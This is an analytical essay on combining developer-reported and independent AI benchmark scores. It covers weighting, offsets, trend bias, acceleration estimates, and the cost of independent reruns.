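WildScores, the dataset that Lin and Lin built for *Balance of Benchmarks*, allows a test with real data. It contains 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, or 10.3% of the possible combinations. The Artificial Analysis data, which Lin and Lin also used, has scores for 64.2% of combinations, but it covers 605 configurations on only 14 benchmarks.

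To build WildScores, Lin and Lin kept benchmarks with at least 15 scored configurations, and then configurations with at least five scores. They also dropped any score for which the published values differed by more than five percentage points, so the dataset leaves out some of the largest disagreements.

Lin and Lin then added Artificial Analysis' results for 13 of the 148 benchmarks. In one version, they added a result only if the developer had already reported that benchmark for the same model. In the other, they added all of Artificial Analysis' results on those benchmarks for models in the dataset. The figures below are for fits that weight every set of scores equally.

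| | Repeat measurements only | All Artificial Analysis scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 13 benchmarks before | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Weight of the 13 benchmarks after | 44.1% | 59.9% |
| Average change in rank | 5.61 places | 11.29 places |

These average moves are 1.6% and 3.2% of the length of the 354-configuration list. Moves of that size would be large near the top, where a few places can separate the leading companies, but the averages do not show where in the list the moves occurred.

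These shifts come from adding data and do not isolate a source offset. Lin and Lin entered the new scores as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, which would absorb any strictness that Artificial Analysis applied equally to every model. The models moved because the 13 benchmarks gained weight, some models gained results they had lacked, and the gap between the two sources varied from model to model.

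The experiment's other weighting rules give some idea of how much each cause contributed. One rule gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions and calculates the weights separately for each model. Under this rule, adding only repeat measurements raised the 13 benchmarks' share slightly, from 33.7% to 35.9%, and models moved 4.20 places on average. The extra weight therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the 5.61 places. When Lin and Lin added all the scores, models moved 11.76 places under this rule, slightly more than under equal weights. Most of the additional scores were first measurements, so the larger movement probably reflects new information about the models.

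Three fits can separate the effect of new data from the effect of a correction:

| Fit | Scores | Source terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers' scores | None |
| 2 | Developers' scores plus independent reruns | None |
| 3 | Same as fit 2 | Included |

In fits 2 and 3, each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, shared by the scores from both sources. Comparing fits 1 and 2 shows the effect of the extra scores, and comparing fits 2 and 3 shows the effect of the correction. All three fits should give each benchmark the same total weight for a given model.

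### Benchmarks measured twice

If a fit gives every score equal weight, a benchmark with two scores gets twice the weight of a benchmark with one. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem in their method, where splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight even though the questions would be the same.

Double weighting can even move a model in the wrong direction. Suppose model A has developer-reported scores on ten benchmarks. Two of them imply an ECI of 154 and the other eight imply 149, for an average of 150.0. Model B's scores imply 150.2 on every benchmark. An independent evaluator then reruns the first two benchmarks for both models. The reruns imply 152 for A, down from 154, and again imply 150.2 for B.

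| Treatment | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reruns | 150.0 | 150.2 | B |
| Every score has full weight | 150.3 | 150.2 | A |
| Two scores share one weight | 149.8 | 150.2 | B |

With full weights, A overtakes B after a rerun gives A lower scores, because A's two best benchmarks now supply four of its 12 scores. Splitting one weight between the two sources keeps each benchmark's influence at a tenth, so A's average falls as it should.

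Lin and Lin measured the effect of repetition alone by adding four exact copies of a benchmark's scores to WildScores, separately for each of eight benchmarks. Under equal weights, models moved 1.95 places on average, and one moved 73 places. When the copies shared the original benchmark's weight, the average fell to 0.15 places. When they also shared that weight in the first step of the fitting procedure, no model moved.

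Independent reruns are useful, unlike copies, because averaging them reduces random error. In a simulation with eight equally weighted capabilities, Lin and Lin added four independent measurements of one capability while holding its total weight fixed. The mean squared error of the overall score fell by 10%, whereas adding exact copies left it unchanged. An analyst who splits a capability's weight among its reruns still gets this reduction in error.

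The analyst has to split a benchmark's weight separately for each model. If the weight were halved for every model, the benchmark would have half its proper influence on a model with only a developer's score. Lin and Lin found a similar problem when only a quarter of the models that had reported a benchmark received the copies. Models moved an average of 0.68 places under equal weights and 0.76 under a rule that set one weight per benchmark for all models, but only 0.15 under a rule that calculated weights for each model.

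Double weighting can also occur between benchmarks with different names, so comparing names is not enough to detect it. MMStar, a test of reasoning about images, takes 345 of its 1,500 questions from another benchmark, MathVista. A leaderboard that Lin and Lin examined averages the scores from both, so it counts some questions twice.

### Removing benchmarks with conflicting protocols

An analyst can also leave out benchmarks with conflicting test settings. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, can cover different date ranges, and scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, can use different levels of grading. Lin and Lin left out 38 benchmarks from WildScores for this reason, which removed 1,750 scores, about a third of the total. They chose the rules for this screen before they looked at any predictions.

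Lin and Lin tested the screen's effect by hiding one group of related benchmarks at a time, estimating capabilities from the rest, and comparing the resulting ranking of models with the hidden scores. They used the same models and the same 66 target benchmarks with and without the screen, so easier targets could not explain an improvement. The table gives the average Spearman correlations for two sets of training benchmarks.

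| Training benchmarks | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Small suite from an older Artificial Analysis index | 0.7433 | 0.7908 |
| Full pool | 0.7941 | 0.8149 |

The full pool predicted the hidden scores better after the screen removed a third of its data. This is some evidence that conflicting protocols had been distorting the ranking, though the increase of 0.021 is a point estimate and could be partly due to chance. The screen also changed the mix of subjects, because it removed whole benchmarks. Repeating the test many times, removing 38 random benchmarks each time, would show how much of the improvement came from the protocols.

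A higher correlation does not necessarily mean the ranking is closer to the truth, because the hidden scores came from developers too. If one company inflated all its results, its models would rank high on both the training benchmarks and the targets, which could raise the correlation. Independent scores would be better targets. The screen also did not remove differences in prompts, output limits and harnesses, so it does not replace the harness terms or source offsets.

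### Donahue's US-China gap

Donahue's project shows how hard it can be to attribute a change in a comparison to provenance. SPAR's page about the project gives three estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones in early 2026:

| Measure | Where the scores come from | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue's own capability fit | Independent evaluations only | About 1.4% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Independent and developer-reported | About 3–5% |
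| Artificial Analysis index | Artificial Analysis' own tests | About 6.8% |

The page attributes the lowest figure to Donahue's fit, which it says "filters out self-reported inflation entirely". That cannot explain the difference between 1.4% and 6.8%, because the Artificial Analysis index also excludes developers' scores. SPAR's methodology page classes Artificial Analysis' data as third-party. The only measure in the table that includes developer-reported scores gives the middle estimate.

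The highest and lowest estimates may come largely from the same measurements. If Donahue's fit used all the independent scores the project collected, about 97% of its data came from Artificial Analysis.

Removing inflated scores would narrow the gap between American and Chinese models only if those scores had helped American models more. Donahue's five-point average difference between developers' and independent scores does not show that they did, since SPAR reports no significant difference between the two countries' developers. If both groups' scores were equally inflated and made up the same share of their data, removing them would leave the national gap about the same. If Chinese models depended more on their developers' scores, removing them would widen it.

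The three measures also use different scales, so their percentages are not comparable. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154.0 and Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 145.3. The difference of 8.7 points is 5.7% of the higher score, but that percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which Epoch chose for convenience. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the difference would still be 8.7 points, and it would be 16% of the higher score. Percentages of the score in Donahue's fit would have the same problem if its scale also has an arbitrary zero.

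Different benchmarks and weights could account for more of the spread. According to SPAR, the Artificial Analysis index combined 14 benchmarks at the time, while the ECI used more than 40 with sparser coverage. SPAR also acknowledges that the three metrics measure different things, which explains the spread better than inflation does.

Measuring the gap between countries in months avoids the problem of scale, because the date on which one country's models matched another's does not depend on the index's units or zero point. By this measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The result still depends on which benchmarks and scores go into the fit.

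In a later comparison of one Chinese model, both the tester and the benchmarks differ. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but ranked below it on the Artificial Analysis index. These results may not conflict, because two equally capable models would often split 35 benchmarks 19 to 16. Claude Fable 5 came out ahead of Kimi K3 in both Moonshot's results and the index.

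Donahue's matched pairs would allow a direct test of the inflation claim. An analyst could fit the same capability equation to the same models and benchmarks, once with the developer's score from each pair and once with the independent score. If both fits used the same scale, the change in the national gap would show how much the source of the scores mattered. With only 194 pairs, the estimate would probably be imprecise, so it would need an interval computed by resampling whole models or developers.

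## Checking how corrections change trends

A trend compares models released at different times, so an error that stays constant over time does not affect it. A provenance correction changes a growth rate only if the error it removes grew or shrank over the period.

### When provenance biases a growth rate

Let g be the average amount by which developer-reported scores inflate estimated capability, and let w be the share of the weight that those scores have in a model's estimate. The average bias at any time is w × g, and the bias in the slope is its rate of change:

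bias in slope = g × (change in w per year) + w × (change in g per year)

If both change over a period, the formula is exact when g and w are the averages of their starting and final values.

The examples below use Ho and colleagues' original scale. One unit on it equals about 24 points on Epoch's ECI scale, since the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 0.84 units, or 20 ECI points. An offset of 0.10 units is therefore about 2.4 ECI points. That size is plausible because raising a score from 72% to 77% adds 1.3 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 3.3 on WeirdML.

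| Case | Offset g | Developer-reported share w | Period | Bias in slope, units per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share falls slowly | 0.10 | 100% to 20% | Four years | −0.02 |
| Share falls quickly | 0.10 | 100% to 20% | One year | −0.08 in that year |
| Offset grows | 0.05 to 0.15 | 50% | Four years | +0.01 |

In the first case, early models' scores have the full inflation and later ones have little, so the measured trend is too shallow. The error of 0.02 units per year is under 4% of a trend of 0.55 units per year. In the second case, the same total error of 0.08 units falls within one year and lowers that year's slope by about 15%, which could easily look like a temporary slowdown.

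The timing of the drop also affects the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole period. If the share dropped all at once in the middle of the four years, a line fitted to evenly spaced models would be too shallow by 0.03 per year instead of 0.02.

The share of developer-reported scores has to be calculated from the models used to estimate the trend. Developers could supply half the scores in a dataset but almost none of the scores for its leading models.

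### Benchmarks with one source

The formula assumes that some benchmarks have scores from both developers and independent evaluators. If each benchmark has only one source, a common offset changes only the benchmarks' estimated difficulties, and the trend stays the same even if developers' share of the data falls sharply.

Suppose models A, B and C have true capabilities of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and developers' scores overstate capability by 0.10. In one dataset, developers report scores for A and B on an old benchmark, and an evaluator tests B and C on a new one. In the other dataset, developers report scores for A and B and the evaluator tests C, all on the same benchmark.

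| Dataset | A to B | B to C | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One source per benchmark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Two sources on one benchmark | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In the first dataset, the fit estimates the old benchmark to be 0.10 units easier than it is, which cancels the inflation. B then links the two benchmarks correctly. In the second dataset, the fit uses a single difficulty for both sources, so C's improvement appears smaller than it was.

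The ECI mostly resembles the first dataset, because Epoch AI places every benchmark in a single source category. A constant offset that all developers share therefore doesn't distort its trend, but an offset that changes over time can. If developers became better at prompting their own models, newer models would gain more than older ones on the same developer-reported benchmark. Each benchmark has only one difficulty value, which cannot correct for a gap that widens over time. Even within one category, a benchmark's scores can come from different sources, because outside leaderboards can mix operators' own tests with results that developers submit.

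The effect of an offset also depends on whether it is constant in logits or in percentage points. If all of a benchmark's scores come from one source, a constant offset in logits is absorbed entirely into the benchmark's estimated difficulty. A constant gap of five percentage points corresponds to more logits near 0% and 100% than near 50%, so the fit may misjudge the benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty.

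### Trends through record-setting models

Capability trends often include only frontier models, those with the highest estimated capability at release. This selection favours models whose capability was overestimated.

Two hypothetical companies keep releasing equally capable models. One company's estimates come from its own scores and are 2.4 ECI points too high, while the other's come from independent tests. The average bias across all models is 1.2 points, but the bias at the frontier is close to 2.4 because the first company sets nearly all the records. If an independent evaluator later takes over testing for the first company's models, the bias falls about twice as much at the frontier as it does on average.

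Random error has a similar effect. With independent errors of 1.5 ECI points, the higher score of two equally capable models is too high by 0.8 points on average, and the highest score of ten is too high by 2.3. If the number of close competitors grew from two to ten over two years, the frontier's slope would be about 0.7 points per year too steep. But estimates for early models are less precise, which could have inflated early records more and made the slope too shallow.

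An analyst should therefore identify the record-setting models again after every correction. In Epoch AI's frontier data from September 2026, three of the 13 reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) beat the previous record by less than one point: o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Lowering their scores by one point each would remove all three from the frontier, but the slope would fall only from 14.2 to 14.1 points per year.

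Errors at the ends of the series change the slope more than errors near the middle. Lowering the score of the first model, o1-mini, by one point would raise the slope by 0.3 points per year, about ten times the effect of an equal error in the score of GPT-5 Pro, which is near the middle.

Another check is to choose the models without looking at their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats its analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Another version interpolates between records, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The main conclusions are the same in every version.

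### Ho and colleagues' trend

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The slow fall in developers' share described above would change this estimate by 0.02, about a fifth of the distance to either end of the interval.

The choice of starting date has a larger effect. The main analysis by Ho and colleagues uses data from 2023 onwards. When they added about 100 earlier scores, the trend fell by 0.13, to 0.42 units per year, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. That drop is more than six times the provenance error in the example.

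Small errors in a slope accumulate in forecasts. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 1.65 units over three years. An error of 0.02 per year in the slope would change that gain by only 0.06 units. But if an analyst mistook a one-year distortion of 0.08 for a lasting change in the growth rate, the forecast would be off by 0.24 units, or more than five months of progress.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the trend depended on the choice of benchmarks by refitting the equation 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median slope was 0.54 units per year, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend does not seem to be due to any small group of benchmarks.

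Randomly removing benchmarks does not test provenance, because it leaves the mix of sources roughly the same. The paper's 38 benchmarks include all 14 that Epoch now lists as developer-reported. If each draw dropped half the benchmarks, the chance of a draw dropping all 14 would be about one in 830,000. Almost every refit would therefore keep some of the 14, and on average the refits would keep the same shift from developers' scores to independent ones. An error that all the refits share does not widen the spread between them.

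### The April 2024 break

Ho and colleagues also looked for an acceleration. They fitted two straight lines to the frontier and estimated the date when the slope changed. The best-fitting date was in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year. This is an increase by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of two they required to count an acceleration as detected.

Their method often detects false accelerations. In simulated data with a constant growth rate, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Noise also delays the detection of real changes. When noise increased eightfold, detection took about four times as long. Differences between sources add noise when the fit has no term for them.

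The break falls in a period when the data were probably moving from older benchmarks, with developers' scores, to newer ones with independent scores. The table shows how this could affect the result if sources were mixed within benchmarks. It assumes an offset of 0.10 units and a fall in developers' share of scores from 100% to 20%. It also assumes that the frontier runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, with 1.1 years before the break and 1.3 after it.

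| When the share fell | Corrected slope before | Corrected slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.352 | 0.689 | 1.95 |
| Entirely before the break | 0.425 | 0.689 | 1.62 |
| Evenly over the whole period | 0.385 | 0.722 | 1.87 |
| Entirely after the break | 0.352 | 0.751 | 2.13 |

The correction can reduce or increase the measured acceleration, depending on when the share of inflated scores fell. If it fell before the break, inflated early scores made progress in that period look too slow, so part of the apparent speed-up is an error. If it fell after the break, the real speed-up was larger than the measured one.

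An offset of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole break. Even if the entire fall came before April 2024, the offset would have to be about 0.46 units to make the two corrected slopes equal. That is about 11 ECI points and nearly four times the 0.12-unit difference between benchmarks that labs do and do not report.

An offset that grows over time could also distort the trend. Reasoning models often have several effort levels, so Epoch's rule of keeping the highest score may inflate their results by chance more than it inflates older models' results. This would make growth look faster around the time of the break, even on benchmarks with a single source.

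### Later estimates of the speed-up

Epoch AI has since repeated the analysis with more data. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and again places the break in April 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis instead fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

| Analysis | Record-setting models | Earlier or non-reasoning slope | Later or reasoning slope | Ratio |
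|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 17 | 8.3 ECI points per year | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data of September 2026 | 10 and 13 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The 90% interval for the ratio in the December data runs from 1.3 to 3.1, which includes all the corrected ratios in the earlier table. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch computed the ratio's interval by resampling the data, which allows for the small number of frontier models but not for an error that many scores share. Neither analysis splits the data by source.

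Measures without developers' scores provide an indirect check. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three:

| Measure | Who ran the tests | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Several sources, including developers | Yes |
| Time horizon | METR, an independent evaluator | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Epoch AI and MathArena | Yes |
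| WeirdML V2 index | WeirdML's own evaluation | No |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Acceleration in this measure and in the mathematics index is good evidence that developers' scores did not create the whole speed-up in the ECI. But these measures cover mostly mathematics and programming, so they do not show how much of the ECI's acceleration is real. The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a speed-up, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models and gives models just five attempts without outside tools.

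Contamination, in which test questions leak into training data, can also raise newer models' scores. It does this no matter who runs the test, so correcting for the source of a score cannot remove this effect.

Using one evaluator does not keep everything else constant either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If an evaluator adds harder tasks to keep up with new models, an analyst still has to check whether the change in tasks affected the trend.

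The newest record may be a sign of a further speed-up. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line gives 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new score is just inside the upper end of the interval. A downward correction of two points would put it well inside. Epoch also changed its fitting method that month, which could explain a small part of the difference.

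### A refit that separates the sources

The simplest test would be to drop all the developer-reported benchmarks and refit the trend, but most of those benchmarks are old and easy by current standards. Removing them would also remove much of the information about weaker models, and might leave some early models with too few scores to enter the index. If the break in the trend changed, the analyst could not tell whether the source of the scores or the loss of easy benchmarks had caused it.

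A better test keeps the benchmarks and replaces the scores. It needs independent reruns of the configurations that developers reported, and four fits:

| Fit | Scores on the 14 developer-reported benchmarks | Source terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers' scores | None |
| 2 | Independent reruns | None |
| 3 | Both, sharing one weight | An offset for each developer, which can change by year |
| 4 | None | None |

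Fits 1 and 2 should contain the same models and benchmarks, so any difference between their trends comes from replacing the scores. Fit 3 can include models that nobody has rerun, with offsets estimated from the matched pairs. Comparing fits 2 and 4 shows how much the trend depends on the old benchmarks themselves. All four fits should leave the other benchmarks' scores unchanged.

For each fit, the analyst would then:

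1. Draw a full set of capabilities, including the uncertainty in any offsets.
2. Find the record-setting models in that draw.
3. Fit two connected lines with a free break date, then again with the break fixed in April 2024.
4. Save both slopes, their ratio and the break date.
5. Repeat for many draws, using the same resampled models in every fit.

The main result is the difference between the ratios in fits 1 and 2, with an interval. If the ratio stays near its original value and the interval is narrow, the source of those scores did not cause the break. If it falls towards one, developers' scores explain much of the apparent speed-up. If the interval is wide, we cannot tell from the reruns whether the source of the scores caused the break.

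Ratios of slopes are safer to compare across fits than the slopes themselves, because each fit has its own scale. Suppose a correction reduced the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix Epoch's scale, from 20 points to 19. Resetting the scale would stretch that distance back to 20, and a slope of 14 points per year elsewhere in the series would become 14.7. The ratio of two slopes in the same fit would not change. Epoch AI advises readers to interpret relative changes in ECI slopes rather than their absolute values.

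The hardest part would be rerunning the early frontier models. All ten non-reasoning record-setters in Epoch's September data are closed models, so an evaluator can test them only if their developers still offer access. For withdrawn models, the analyst would have to search for old independent results or rely on offsets from the same developer's other models. Open models such as Llama 2-70B are easier to rerun, and doing so would improve the links between old and new benchmarks, but it would not directly correct the record-setting scores.

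The statistics should be manageable, since Epoch already fits separate versions of the index to groups of benchmarks. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version. Grouping by source would use similar code but require a source label on each score.

Before paying for reruns, an analyst could add source effects to Ho and colleagues' simulations, which have none. The simulated models would improve at a constant rate, while the share of scores reported by developers would fall as it did in the real data. If the method detected an acceleration much more often than it did without source effects, the changing mix of sources would be a serious alternative explanation for the break. The analyst could also vary the size of the source effects to find how large they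 must be to justify the cost of the reruns.

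## Deciding when to stop pooling

Whether to pool depends on the conclusion the analyst wants to draw. The same dataset can be good enough to show that capability rose over a decade but too weak to show which of two new models is better. The tests below are ordered so that the analyst checks whether the data can estimate an offset before examining its size.

| Test | The data fail if | What to do then |
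|---|---|---|
| 1. Overlap | No shared configurations connect the sources | Use bounds, separate fits or new runs instead of an estimated offset |
| 2. Likeness | The shared configurations are unlike those that need correcting | Treat the offset as an assumption and widen its range |
| 3. Spread | Offsets vary by more than the difference of interest | Call the models tied, or compare them on one source's scores |
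| 4. Settings | The scores that decide the result have unknown configurations | Drop those scores, or allow for every plausible setting |
| 5. Reversal | Some plausible offset reverses the conclusion | Report a range, or run new tests |

If the data fail any of tests 1 to 4, the analyst cannot rely on an estimated correction. The reversal test shows whether the conclusion depends on one. If the conclusion holds under every plausible offset, the analyst can draw it from pooled data even when the sources do not overlap.

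The analyst should write down the statistical model and the plausible range of offsets before looking at the results, because it is easy afterwards to choose a range that supports a preferred conclusion. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, argues in its guidance document AI 800-3 that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for the analysis.

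### Running the tests

The search for disconnected groups, described with the offset equation, settles the overlap test.

To test whether new matched pairs resemble older ones, the analyst can estimate the offset from the older pairs and use it to predict the gaps in the new ones. Suppose the older pairs give an offset of 5 points, but 20 new pairs have a mean gap of 12. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 11 points, chance alone would typically move the mean of 20 pairs by about 11/√20, or 2.5 points. The prediction is off by 7 points, nearly three times that amount, so the old offset does not suit the new models. The same check works across benchmark types, for instance by using gaps on question-answering tests to predict gaps on agent tasks.

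The spread test needs the variation that remains after averaging. Take two models from different companies, each with ten developer-reported scores, whose averages differ by 2 points. Let gaps vary by 11 points around each company's own offset, and let those offsets vary by 3 points between companies, as in the partial pooling example. If the gaps are independent, provenance alone gives the lead a standard error of:

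√(2 × (3² + 11²/10)) ≈ 6.5 points

With 100 scores for each model, the standard error would still be 4.5 points, so more developer-reported scores cannot resolve a two-point lead.

An unrecorded setting matters only if it could change the conclusion. Kimi K3's results on GPQA Diamond range from 84.9% at low effort to 93.1% at maximum. If the dataset does not record the effort level, another model scoring 90% could be ahead of Kimi K3 or behind it.

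For the reversal test, it helps to calculate the offset at which the conclusion would change and compare it with the plausible range. Readers who disagree with the range can then judge the conclusion for themselves.

### Two close models and a ten-year trend

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 16 days earlier, has 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. Suppose that in the week of o3's release, an analyst had reached the same two estimates using only the companies' own scores.

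The trend examples used an average inflation of 2.4 ECI points. If each company's inflation could be anywhere from zero to twice that, the two companies' inflation could differ by up to 4.8 points in either direction. The true lead could then be anywhere from −2.4 to +7.2 points.

Suppose a larger version of the dataset shows the frontier rising by 80 points over ten years. If the earliest scores had the full 4.8 points of inflation and the latest had none, the true rise would be 84.8 points. In the opposite case it would be 75.2, so the average rate would be between 7.5 and 8.5 points per year.

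| Test | o3 against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ten-year trend |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Fails: no outsider has tested either model yet | Fails for early models that nobody reran |
| Likeness | Fails: the only matched pairs come from older models | Fails: the only matched pairs come from newer models |
| Spread | Fails: a possible 4.8-point difference in offsets against a 2.4-point lead | Passes: 4.8 points against 80 |
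| Settings | Fails if the effort levels are unknown | Early settings are often missing, but the rise is far larger than their likely effect |
| Reversal | Fails | Passes |

Both uses of the data fail the overlap and likeness tests. The trend still holds because the error is small compared with ten years of growth, but the comparison of the two models is off by the full error.

The two ends of a long trend also share no benchmarks, which makes the trend less reliable. If the analyst misjudged the link between old and new benchmarks by 4.8 points in the same direction at each of four changes of benchmark, the total error would be about 19 points, and the average rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 10 points per year. Capability would still have risen a great deal, but the analyst could not justify a precise growth rate.

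Claims about acceleration are harder to support than claims about a ten-year average. Epoch AI's slopes, for example, are 8.3 points per year before April 2024 and 15.5 after it. If inflation could move by 4.8 points between the start of the data and the break, and back again by the end, the true ratio of the later slope to the earlier one could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.9. Under that assumption, the data support a speed-up but leave its size uncertain.

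### Alternatives to a pooled estimate

The simplest alternative to pooling is to use only independent scores. This removes the effect of developers' choices about prompts and settings, but outsiders cannot always measure the model that interests them. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safety measures made it impossible to measure that model's capabilities directly. A score taken with the safety classifiers on can change whenever Anthropic retunes them. The public cannot use the version without classifiers, so the developer's own result may be the only measurement of it.

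Another option is to fit each source separately and compare only rankings and ratios of slopes, since each fit has its own scale. If every fit supports a conclusion, that conclusion does not depend on an offset between the sources.

AI companies face the same problem with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that each company measures loss with its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the curves but not the values.

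Bounds are the easiest alternative because they require no new data. In the example above, the analyst could report that o3 leads unless OpenAI's inflation exceeds Google's by more than 2.4 ECI points.

### The cost of new runs

New tests on a set of anchor models can supply missing matched pairs. If the developer has already published a score, each pair needs only one new run. For pairs with a spread s and a target standard error e, the number required is:

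n = (s/e)²

Given the 11-point spread in Donahue's data, a target of one point requires 121 pairs, a two-point target about 30, and a half-point target 484.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which would not be quite true of twelve models tested on ten benchmarks. If the models came from twelve companies whose offsets vary by 3 points, the standard error would be √(3²/12 + 11²/120), or 1.3 points. With only four companies, the standard error of the industry-wide average could not fall below 1.5 points, however many benchmarks the evaluator ran. This limit does not apply if those four companies are the only ones in the dataset.

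Fewer runs may be enough within one benchmark, because much of the 11-point spread probably comes from mixing simple question-answering tests with agent tasks. The table uses the GPQA Diamond pairs from earlier.

| Matched pairs | Spread | Pairs needed for a one-point standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All of Donahue's benchmarks | 11 points | 121 |
| GPQA Diamond, all ten pairs | 3.0 | 9 |
| GPQA Diamond, Epoch's eight | 1.6 | 3 |

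The large difference between the last two rows comes mostly from one older model with a ten-point gap, so planning for nine runs is safer than planning for three. The resulting offset would apply only to GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Pro might need many more runs, given the 5.7-point gaps between scores from testers using scaffolds with the same name.

The price of an evaluation run varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that running this Z.ai model through the nine evaluations in its index cost $1,238.50, or about $138 per evaluation. At that price, 121 runs would cost about $17,000 and nine about $1,200. Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per task of $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with $0.68 for GLM-5.3. The two figures may come from different versions of the index, but if the ratio held, 121 runs of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost roughly $650,000.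 These estimates exclude staff time and failed runs.

If Donahue's 194 pairs are independent, the standard error of the overall mean is already below one point. New money is therefore better spent on pairs for the developers, benchmarks and years that lack them. A good anchor set is chosen before any results are known. It includes models from every developer whose scores need correcting, covers the range of scores in the dataset, and has some models with downloadable weights so that later evaluators can repeat the runs. Epoch AI lists infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons among the next steps for its index.

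### CAISI's own runs

CAISI chose independent scores for its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fitted its capability estimates to 35 models on 16 benchmarks and controlled token budgets and agent scaffolding to keep the results comparable. It ran V4 Pro on its own rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. Two of the benchmarks were not public: a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, CAISI's own test of moving software between programming languages.

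The statistical model is simpler than Epoch's and uses individual tasks instead of average scores. Model i solves task j with probability:

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and every task has the same slope. CAISI gave equal weight to its five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area, then converted θ to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

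CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Combining CAISI's scores for American models with DeepSeek's score for its own model could therefore have favoured DeepSeek. CAISI avoided this problem by testing all the models itself.

Even so, the data cannot separate every pair of models:

| Comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro (800 ± 28) | Other model | Difference, with 95% interval |
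|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 460 ± 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 199 ± 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 ± 54 |

The intervals in the last column assume independent errors. V4 Pro clearly trails GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but its lead over GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance. If CAISI had used developers' scores, a difference of 0.20 logits between two companies' offsets would have shifted a comparison of their models by about 36 points. That shift is most of V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini and less than a fifth of its deficit to Opus 4.6.

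CAISI's approach suits its question of how far one new model trails current rivals. It would be much less suited to measuring a ten-year trend, because CAISI would have to run the old models too.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic pools its data with Epoch's but limits the comparisons it draws from them. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, an internal version of Epoch's index. Anthropic fitted its own results and Epoch's public data together so that both would share one difficulty scale. The dataset has about 300 models, mostly from Epoch, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

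Few models and benchmarks connect the two halves of the dataset. Anthropic calls this link sparse and warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. An error in the link could move all of Anthropic's models up or down relative to other companies' models while barely changing comparisons among its own.

Two OpenAI models show how far the scales can differ. Both indexes set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

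| Model | AECI, from oaoage's summary | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Gain from o1 to o3 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

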